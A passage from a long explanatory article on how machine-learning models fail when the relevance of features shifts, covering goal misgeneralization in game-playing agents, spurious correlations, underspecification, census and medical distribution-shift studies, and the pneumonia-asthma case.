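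Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. Randomising its position in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failures, and randomising it in more levels reduced them further. Because the researchers varied only the coin's placement, they could attribute the failures to its fixed position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that a network could find the coin anywhere in the level after training that spread it evenly over only the rightmost 20 per cent.

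Applying either percentage to another task would be risky. In a maze game where the target was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The network kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

Two more of their games are relevant to the five ways. In one, they trained a network to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, so the preference must have come from the network or the training procedure. A ridge penalty would have split the weight between two such features, but this network relied mostly on colour.

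The other game rewarded the player for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test the rules were the same, but there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The network still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### Why a network uses a clue it doesn't need

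A spurious feature is one that correlates with the outcome in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, like the grass in most photographs of cows. Networks use such features even when the valid feature, such as the cow's shape, is sufficient by itself. To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied deliberately easy tasks, where the valid feature predicts every outcome and a simple linear rule can use it.

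Part of their explanation is geometric and concerns the max-margin rule, which has the smallest weights that still give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose each photograph has a shape score, positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background score of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most of the cows are on grass. Some of these are hard to recognise, and the lowest shape score among them is 0.5. The few cows on sand happen to include no hard ones, and their lowest shape score is 2. The camels have the same scores as the cows with the signs reversed, so most of them are on sand.

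A rule that uses only shape needs a weight of 2 to bring the hardest cow up to 1. A rule with a weight of 0.8 on shape and 0.6 on background does the job as well:

$$0.8\times 0.5+0.6\times 1=1,\qquad 0.8\times 2-0.6\times 1=1.$$

The squares of its weights add up to 1, compared with 4 for the rule that uses only shape, so this is the max-margin rule. When a hard-to-recognise cow later appears on sand, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the rule classifies it as a camel, although the shape-only rule would have classified it correctly.

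The example depends on the larger group containing harder cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found evidence for this in real images: the more training images a max-margin rule had to fit, the larger the weights it needed. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder images. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the cases that break the pattern, divided by the size needed to fit all the cases, using valid features alone in both. For a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1, they prove that its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

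$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

If almost no training case breaks the pattern, $r$ is close to zero. At $r=0.01$, the spurious weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the feature moves a score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify a case with a margin of 1. At $r=0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11.

The rest of their explanation concerns training time. At the start, all cases have about the same error, so the first step increases each weight according to how well its feature agrees with the outcome. If the background matches the animal in 90 per cent of cases, its weight increases 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as that of a feature that always matches. Later steps reduce the reliance on the background, but slowly: it falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. At that rate, halving the reliance that remains after 1,000 steps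 takes about a million steps.

To isolate this effect, the researchers made a dataset in which the spurious feature was uninformative, then duplicated the images that fit the pattern until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but the network trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature.

They also tested ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They drew a line across each photograph, whose colour tended to match the class during training but not in the test. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent or more. In another version, the line was unrelated to the class, and the researchers only made it brighter in the test, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy fell by about 27 per cent or more. The lender worried that a feature that had never mattered would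 get no weight when it became decisive. The bright line shows the opposite mistake, in which a feature that still doesn't matter changes the prediction.

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to label photographs of faces as male or female, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When the test photographs had hair colours that were absent from training, average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 87.8 per cent. When hair colour was correlated with the label in training and that correlation changed in the test, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 28.3 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50, so the networks must often have relied on hair colour even when it conflicted with the face. This is the risk of relying on a redundant feature once it no longer matches the feature it used to accompany.

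### Equal scores, different models

McCormick's 22 models did about equally well on held-out cases but disagreed once he changed the copied feature. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out cases. They looked for such models in working systems by training the same kind of model several times and giving each version a stress test, which changes one particular feature.

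In one medical example, they trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on 287 cases from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' performance varied significantly more on the new camera than expected from the ordinary test (p = 0.007).

In another example, 15 models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from patients' records. Their scores on the ordinary test were close, between 34.59 and 36.61. D'Amour and colleagues then altered parts of the records that reflect hospital routine, such as the time of day. This changed 1,417 decisions by one model and 1,560 by another that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Only 570 of the changed decisions were the same for both models, and the other 1,837 changed for just one of them.

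A patient's prediction can therefore depend on a random number that nobody chose for a medical reason, and the hospital wouldn't see this from the ordinary scores. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with rankings. In one of their comparisons, the network with the lowest ordinary score came second of six after the link between hair colour and label changed.

Stress tests can reveal such differences before anyone uses the model, but somebody has to think of the right test. A hospital that knows it will buy new cameras can test the model with them. The lender could test its model on cases involving failing employers only if it suspected that liquidation might matter, and it would still need outcomes, or a loan officer's judgment, to tell which model was right.

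### Falling back on the average

In these tests, most of the input still looked familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied inputs that look strange as a whole, such as handwritten digits rotated further and further from upright. Across eight datasets of images and text, the networks' predictions tended to drift towards a constant, contrary to the common view that they become erratic and overconfident. The constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. If 5 per cent of the lender's past borrowers defaulted, that prediction would be a 5 per cent risk for everybody.

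The reason seems to be that a strange input's signal shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds constants called biases. Training fits the weights to the signals that familiar inputs produce. A strange input matches the weights less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what two kinds of network would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant prediction.

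Whether this is a safe fallback depends on what the developer trains the network to predict. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible answer. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain, and a network that drifts towards it becomes cautious. But if a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 10 on a default, the average loan earns 0.45 at a default rate of 5 per cent, so a lending network that reverts to the average would approve the strangest applications. It would refuse them only if a default cost more than 19 times what a repaid loan earns.

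Kang and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, and they don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the drift toward a constant makes sense for networks whose outputs have a fixed range, such as probabilities, or whose layers rescale their signals. A network that predicts a quantity with no fixed range, without such rescaling, can instead produce ever more extreme values as inputs get stranger. The paper adds that the constant may in some respects be more dangerous, because a plausible middling figure arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

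This applies to the woman with the failing employer only up to a point. A risk of 5 per cent would look normal to a loan officer. But her application differs from past ones in only one column, so there is little reason to expect the network to treat it as unusual. A formerly irrelevant feature is even less likely to trigger the drift, because all its values already appear in past cases.

### Retraining the last layer

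Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network which gives a feature no weight often still encodes it. The last layer of a classifier works much like the lender's logistic regression, except that its inputs are features that the earlier layers have computed from the raw data. Kirichenko and her co-authors kept the earlier layers of networks that had learned to rely on spurious features, and refitted the last layer on a small set of cases in which the misleading pattern no longer held. This often restored good performance on the cases that the networks had been getting wrong, because the earlier layers had already encoded the valid feature and the last layer had given it too little weight.

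The kidney study offers some independent support. D'Amour and colleagues trained one model without the time stamps and found that they could still predict the time of day from its internal state with about 85 per cent accuracy. Networks can therefore encode facts that aren't directly in their inputs. This is useful when the fact is valid, but it means deleting a column doesn't reliably remove its influence.

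Retraining helps redundant features most. If a network has encoded both loss of pay and liquidation, refitting the last layer on a few dozen borrowers with failing employers but full salaries could separate the effects of the two. A formerly irrelevant feature can also recover, provided that the earlier layers still encode some information about it and that the new cases date from after the wage fund closed. Refitting on new cases alone also prevents 1,000 old borrowers from outweighing 20 recent ones. If 18 of those 20 defaulted, a standard 95 per cent interval for the default rate would run from 68 to 99 per cent, which is wide but enough to reject the old weight of zero.

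If a feature is rare, retraining helps only to the extent that the lender can find more cases, since three borrowers provide too little information whether the lender retrains one layer or the whole network. A constant feature is harder still. Nothing in training pushed the earlier layers to encode it, so the lender would probably have to retrain those layers too. If a feature was never recorded, retraining cannot help unless other columns happen to reveal it.

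Even in the best case, someone has to know which pattern has broken and collect outcomes that show it. Armstrong and colleagues tried to reduce this requirement in CoinRun. They gave their program 50 levels with the coin in a new place but no rewards, and it produced two candidate goals that both fitted the training data: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then picked the right goal from a pair of images. After further training towards that goal, the network got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, up from 59.1 per cent for the original network. A version that pursued both goals, without a person choosing between them, got it in 65.4 per cent. The method is proprietary and two of the researchers worked for the company that developed it, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the idea suits the lender's situation, because a loan officer can easily answer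 a question about liquidation that cannot be settled from 10,000 records.

The failure rates in all these experiments depend on how often the researchers chose to break the pattern. The experiments can show that a fixed coin or a coloured line causes a network to fail, but only records of real people can show how often a feature's relevance changes outside the laboratory.

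## Studies of records about people: how often relevance changes

Census surveys, medical records and loan files allow a more natural test than a video game because no experimenter decides how often a pattern breaks. Researchers train a model on people from one place or period, test it on people from another, and measure how much accuracy it loses. But that loss can have more than one cause. An income model may do worse in a new state because more people there have jobs that are hard to classify, or because the same job pays differently.

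### Changed inputs or a changed relation

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a way to separate these causes. In its main example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent in Maryland. To explain the nine-point gap, the researchers construct a shared population from the kinds of people common in both states. They train a second classifier to guess people's state from their features, and give the most weight to those whose state it cannot guess with confidence. Both states have the same mix of features in this shared population, so any remaining difference in error must come from a change in how those features relate to employment.

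As before, let $S$ be the past population and $T$ the new one. Let $C$ be the shared population, and let $e_S(x)$ and $e_T(x)$ be the model's error rates among people with features $x$ in the past and new populations. The increase in error is then

$$\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_S=\big(E_C[e_S]-E_S[e_S]\big)+E_C[e_T-e_S]+\big(E_T[e_T]-E_C[e_T]\big),$$

where $E_C$ is an average over the shared population, and $E_S$ and $E_T$ are averages over the other two. The middle term is the loss from a change of relation. The brackets on either side measure losses from changed inputs: the left one is large if Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, and the right one if it has kinds of people who were rare or absent there.

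In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to five large datasets, which they collectively call WhyShift. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the other two record taxi rides and traffic accidents. The table shows seven comparisons that the researchers picked to represent a range of shifts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Outcome | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from a change of relation |
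|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi | Hawaii | Moved home in the past year | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City | Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska | Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California | Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
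| Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | Income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last comparison artificially by changing the mix of ages within one state. The others are natural, and in the five that involve a change of place, most of the loss comes from a change of relation. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern more widely when they examined 169 pairs of populations. Where accuracy fell by more than eight points, a change of relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2 per cent of the pairs. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 80 per cent.) With a threshold of 60 per cent of the loss instead of half, the proportion is 70.2 per cent.

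Of the 169 pairs, 150 come from training a model in one state and testing it in the other 50 places in the survey, for three outcomes, so the pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. The relation also held up better in some comparisons than the headline figure suggests. Over seven years in New York, changes in the relation accounted for little of the loss, though this is only one outcome in one state. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports an argument that all tables of records have an order in time, so tests should use later cases than the training data. In five older benchmarks, including one on reoffending, Liu and colleagues trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest, and the results were nearly as good as when they trained on the smallest group itself.

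As with the closure of the wage fund, whether a rise in error counts as a change of relation depends on which columns the data have. Suppose the lender's model predicts that everybody will repay. One new applicant in ten has a failing employer, and 90 per cent of these applicants default, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The model's error rate rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If the lender has a column for failing employers and past borrowers with failing employers repaid as reliably as others, the method attributes all eight points to a change of relation. If the column exists but no past borrower had a failing employer, the shared population contains nobody with one, and the method attributes the eight points to changed inputs. If the column doesn't exist, the method again attributes them to a change of relation.

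We would therefore expect this high share of changed relations if these datasets lack important columns, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they do. They point out that a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, while nine facts from a census form leave out much of what determines income.

The eight-point threshold also excludes rare facts. If only one applicant in a thousand has a failing employer, the model's accuracy falls by 0.08 points. A drop of eight points would require about a hundred times as many such applicants. The WhyShift figures are therefore good evidence that relations often change between places for large groups, but they provide almost none about facts that are decisive for a few people.

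### From California to Puerto Rico

Of their examples, Liu and colleagues study the income model most closely. They trained it on data from 20,000 Californians, using a method that combines many decision trees. It was right for 81.4 per cent of people in California and 71.8 per cent in Puerto Rico.

To find where the relation had changed, the researchers fitted one model to each place within the shared population, then used a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers reasoned that such jobs depend on communication and that most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish, but the dataset had no column for how well a person speaks English. They added one from the Census Bureau's survey, which included a question about this.

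The new model was right for 81.5 per cent of people in California and 79.7 per cent in Puerto Rico. Adding the column therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in California, where the model was trained, and by nearly eight in Puerto Rico. Anyone who chose columns by how much they improved accuracy in California would have left it out.

This may be less of a success than it appears. In the Puerto Rican records that Liu and colleagues describe, 89.4 per cent of people earn less than $50,000, compared with 58.9 per cent in California. Predicting a low income for every Puerto Rican would have been right more often than either model. If weak English goes with low pay in the Californian data, the new column would lower the predicted incomes of many Puerto Ricans, and almost any change that lowers them improves accuracy. Language may matter for particular careers, as the researchers suggest,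 or the column may partly indicate that a person lives in a place with lower wages.

The distinction matters because the method counts a general fall in incomes as a change of relation. If everybody's odds of a high income were lower by the same factor in Puerto Rico, no feature would have become more relevant, and the lender's simple correction to the odds would repair the predictions. Cai and colleagues mention that their method also works with the outcome in place of the features, which would help identify such a shift.

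The new column made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues moved the Californian model to South Dakota. So the fact worth adding depends on the destination, and finding it took outcomes from Puerto Rico as well as knowledge of the island. The researchers also tried adding 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data instead of adding the column. Choosing those cases from the group where the two models disagreed worked better than choosing them at random. This method also requires outcomes from the new place, though not many.

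Changing the algorithm helped less. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including several that minimise the worst error over a range of possible shifts, and none was consistently better. Accuracy in California was a poor guide to accuracy in Puerto Rico. Across thousands of versions of the models, it accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation there, compared with 84 per cent when only the mix of ages changed. The same team later extended the work to eight datasets and 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025). Changes of relation were still the most common kind of shift, and the methods designed for robustness still did no better than ordinary ones.

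### Do causes transfer better?

A common proposal is to train models only on features that cause the outcome. For example, losing pay causes people to default on loans, while a shopping habit might only accompany default in one town. A model that ignores the habit should do better in the next town. A theorem supports this idea by showing that a model of the mechanism linking causes to outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes to the features, provided that the features include every direct cause of the outcome and the mechanism stays the same.

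Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the proposal on 16 tasks, such as predicting income, unemployment, diabetes, voting and death in hospital. They took 14 of the tasks from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection that pairs each training population with a different test population. They used published research to sort each task's features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included features that plausibly affect the outcome and features with effects in both directions.

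In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure was in neither group, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and compared the best ones. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were at least as accurate as models with only causal features, within the margin of error, in both the original and new populations. They also usually lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to the new population. The one exception was predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model lost less because it predicted the more common outcome for everybody. Even adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the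 diabetes task, improved the causal models in the new population in all five tasks that had such features.

They checked the result by removing causal features one at a time and by testing 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost no set did significantly better than using all the features. The exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new population improved when they removed the column for the skill that the question tested, although that skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

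The small size of the causal sets weakens the comparison somewhat. In the hospital-death task, only five of 7,491 features qualified as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The comparison using arguably causal features is more informative because those sets were larger, and models using them also did no better than models using all the features.

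Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal labels and the shifts in these tests may not be the relevant ones. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal models and full models. Many of the features labelled as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome had changed most, including race and place of birth in the income task. Many other features had hardly changed, so a model that used them had an advantage. They suspect that some labels were wrong or that unrecorded causes were interfering. For example, the relation between birthplace and income can differ between states if it depends on something the survey omits.

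They also generated artificial data to show when causal models win. Simplified to a single non-causal clue $r$, their formula is

$$y=ax+sbr+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $s$ is 1 in training. Suppose that $b$ is 1, that $x$ and $r$ are unrelated, and that the clue and the noise both have a variance of 1. A model with both features has an average squared error of $1+(1-s)^2$ in the new population, and a model with only the cause has $1+s^2$. If nothing changes, the full model wins by 1 to 2. If the clue reverses its meaning, so that $s$ is −1, the full model loses by 5 to 2. They break even at $s=0.5$, so in this example the clue can lose up to half of its effect before the causal model becomes the better choice.

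Nastl and Hardt had also found in simulations that causal models do better only when the shift is strong, and they don't dispute the theorem. The disagreement is mainly about how often its conditions hold in practice. Nastl and Hardt seem to have the better case for ordinary tables of personal data. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined only three tasks and didn't test a better causal set. Their diagnosis also relies on outcomes from the new population, and a lender with enough of those could retrain its model instead.

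Leaving out shopping habits protects a model against a clue that stops working, but it doesn't help with a feature that was constant in past cases, even one that is a cause, such as liquidation.

### Models with experience of other tables

A newer approach is to train a neural network on millions of datasets, many of them artificial, with outcomes that a computer has generated from randomly chosen causal rules. The trained network, called a tabular foundation model, takes the lender's past cases as part of its input and predicts a new applicant's outcome without changing its weights. The best-known family of these models is TabPFN. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes the process as approximate Bayesian inference and says that training on many causal environments could help when the mix of features changes.

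The artificial tables supply a prior. If liquidation never varied among the past borrowers, a foundation model's answer for the woman depends on what usually happened to such columns in those tables. This prior may be more sensible than the zero implied by a ridge penalty, but it contains no information about liquidation.

In tests so far, tabular foundation models have shown no special resistance to shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on predicting repayment of home-equity loans, high levels of lead in children's blood, and voting. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. That probability fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in the new populations. The largest drops came when the researchers divided children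 by household poverty, and the smallest when they tested voting models on people in the American South. Models that did better in the original population generally did better in the new one too, but their scores did not fall any less.

The paper states that every model lost performance on every dataset, but it also mentions a few small improvements. Its measure depends only on how a model ranks people, so it would miss changes in the accuracy of the predicted risks that leave the ranking unchanged. Still, losses of this size fit the pattern for older models. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports accuracy losses ranging from benign to catastrophic across a wider set of 14 datasets, some of them images and text converted into tables.

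Average losses can also hide large differences between groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) moved TabPFN between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Its average score fell only from 79.6 to 78.2, but its score for the worst-served group, already about 13 points below the average, fell from 66.8 to 64.2. The newer TabPFN-3.5 had almost identical scores. A method designed to protect the worst-served group raised that group's post-move score to 68.3, but lowered its score within Massachusetts by about six points.

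A score for a group is still an average, and the woman with the failing employer doesn't belong to any group these tests examine. Researchers have to look at individual errors to find a fact that was decisive for one person.

### Asking the families

One team did this with children's school grades. The Fragile Families study, now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, has followed thousands of families who had a child around 2000 in 20 large American cities. Its researchers interviewed the children, their parents, carers and teachers, and tested the children's development. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15 from the study's data up to age nine.

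To predict school grades, they had 12,942 features and 2,121 children to train on. The best model achieved an $R^2$ of 0.19 on new children, where 0 means no better than guessing the average grade and 1 means perfect prediction. Its average squared error was 19 per cent smaller than with that guess, so its typical error, the square root of the average squared error, was only 10 per cent smaller. Predictions for the other five outcomes were also poor.

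Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why. They chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. None of the children had been in the training data. The team did 114 interviews with 73 people. Each family's main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the family towards a convenient explanation.

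A girl the researchers call Bella had married parents with steady jobs and, according to her mother, a happy childhood. Her father died after the age-nine survey. By 15 she was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. During the term the study happened to measure, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

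Other relevant facts existed by age nine, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too coarsely. One girl's social network, for example, seemed particularly important. The missing facts tended to differ from child to child, and the interviews didn't reveal a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions for everyone. In the Puerto Rican example, by contrast, one column seemed to help many people at once.

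Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to divide the average squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(E[Y\mid X]-\hat f(X))^2\big].$$

$Y$ is the outcome and $\hat f(X)$ is the model's prediction from the features $X$. The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. The second, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction for those people and their true average outcome.

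For the 200 borrowers in the first section, predicting a 5 per cent chance of default gave an average squared error of 0.0475, and predicting 10 per cent gave 0.05. If 5 per cent is the true default rate for people with their features, the 0.0475 is irreducible and the extra 0.0025 is learning error, which data on more borrowers or a better algorithm can remove.

"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with these features and this outcome. An unrecorded feature adds to irreducible error. Once it is recorded, a model could learn how it affects the outcome, but if the feature is constant or rare in the training data, the error can remain as learning error. The $R^2$ of 0.19 doesn't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible and how much is learning error. With six times as many features as children, learning error could be substantial even for the best model.

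The interviews cannot settle this either. The researchers chose many of the children because the model had predicted their outcomes poorly, so the interviews don't show how common such events are among all children. Families may also attach too much importance to a memorable event. Many teenagers lose a parent without leaving school, and nobody can observe how Bella would have done if her father had lived. The explanation for Charles is more convincing because his grades improved after he moved back upstairs.

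These forecasts also covered six years, which makes them harder than many decisions about loans or bail. No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded Bella's loss or Charles's basement, but the lender can ask about the woman's employer when she applies. A school that made its forecast at the start of Charles's bad term could also have asked where he was studying. But to predict his grades from the answer, it would have needed to know already how a nearby games console affects unsupervised teenagers' schoolwork, because few of the 2,121 children in the training data are likely to have moved their lessons to a basement.

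## Reports on systems used for decisions about individuals

Researchers forecast Bella's and Charles's grades for a competition, so the forecasts affected neither child. Hospitals, exam boards and insurers, however, use predictions to decide where a patient gets treatment, which grade a pupil receives or how long a nursing home stay lasts. Four cases are well known: a group of pneumonia models from the 1990s, a hospital alarm for sepsis, the formula that replaced England's school exams in 2020, and an American tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital.

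### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research team in Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than hospital and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. It used data from 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 per cent of whom died. The models used up to 46 features from the first 48 hours of each stay, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma.

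The models looked safe by the usual measures. Seven of the eight could pick out a group of about 435 of the 4,352 test patients in which no more than two died. One of the methods produced readable if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) made this method more cautious by counting a death in the low-risk group as many times worse than an unnecessary "high risk" label. When a death counted 30 times as much, the rules put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group and 15 of them (1 per cent) died, which was about the rate the team's doctors were prepared to accept.

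One rule the program found gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017), who had trained his team's neural network, recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

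The rule was therefore true of the records, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to whom to send home. Let $x$ be a patient's recorded features and $a$ the care the patient receives. A model that doesn't take in the care learns an average over what doctors used to do:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a P(\text{death}\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x).$$

Suppose that 90 per cent of patients with asthma went to intensive care, where 5 per cent died, and the rest went to an ordinary ward, where 15 per cent died. The model learns a risk of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 per cent, well below the average of 11 per cent. Even if 25 per cent of such patients would die at home, that rate has zero weight in the sum because nobody in the database stayed at home.

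This case involves two of the five ways. The care each patient received after admission is an unrecorded feature, and asthma was a proxy for it. The place of treatment, which is decisive for a patient about to be sent home, is a constant feature, because a column for it would have held the same value in all 14,199 rows. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of different sizes and found that accuracy improved little beyond about 3,000 patients.

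Both early papers acknowledge that the database contained only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues say they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption probably fails for patients with asthma. They considered the ideal remedy, a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but rejected it as unethical because it would have left some severely ill people at home.

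*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team did not use the neural network on patients, although it was the most accurate model. The rule program had found the asthma pattern, so the network had surely found it too. The team could have corrected that one error, for example by retraining without the asthma patients. But nobody could read the network's weights to find out which other groups it wrongly rated as safe. Perhaps pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, and the network might have rated them as safe to send home. The team decided to use only models it could inspect, such as logistic regression. That model had the same fault, but a person could change its asthma weight by hand.

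Their worry about other patterns turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same data. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, all of which a doctor can inspect. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression did (0.857 against 0.843, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care, but say that this needs investigation.

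The curves also revealed a gap in the records. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91 per cent of patients, because the database used zero for any value that was normal or missing. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so it is unclear what risk a model should assign to a patient whose doctor enters 80.

Two papers disagree about how to repair the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* proposes setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that this fixes only a symptom. On its account, the model correctly predicted who dies under usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who would die if sent home. Changing a few weights that look odd to a doctor leaves all the others fitted to outcomes under usual care.

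This objection seems valid but limited. The team had published the underlying assumption from the start, and Caruana himself makes a similar point. He says an insurer setting aside money for future patients should use the asthma pattern, because it expects hospitals to keep treating asthma patients intensively. The pattern is wrong only for deciding on treatment. He also warns against deleting the asthma column before training, because related features such as wheezing can then take over its weight, as happened with the time stamps in the kidney study. Setting the weight to zero after training avoids this, but the model then gives asthma patients the same risk as otherwise similar people without asthma, which is too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at home.

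The quantity the doctors wanted the model to predict is open to argument. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes it as the risk of death if every patient received care of the same quality. In the example above, that would be 15 per cent for an asthma patient on an ordinary ward. But a doctor choosing between hospital and home needs to compare the same patient's risk in each place, which is 5 per cent in intensive care and 25 per cent at home. A patient with a 30 per cent risk in either place is sicker, but admission would not improve their chance of survival.

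Even a model that was right at first could become wrong through use. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls this the prediction paradox. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, treatment changes, and the predictions may no longer hold because they described outcomes under the old treatment. If hospitals had begun sending asthma patients home, the 6 per cent figure would have stopped matching the records too.

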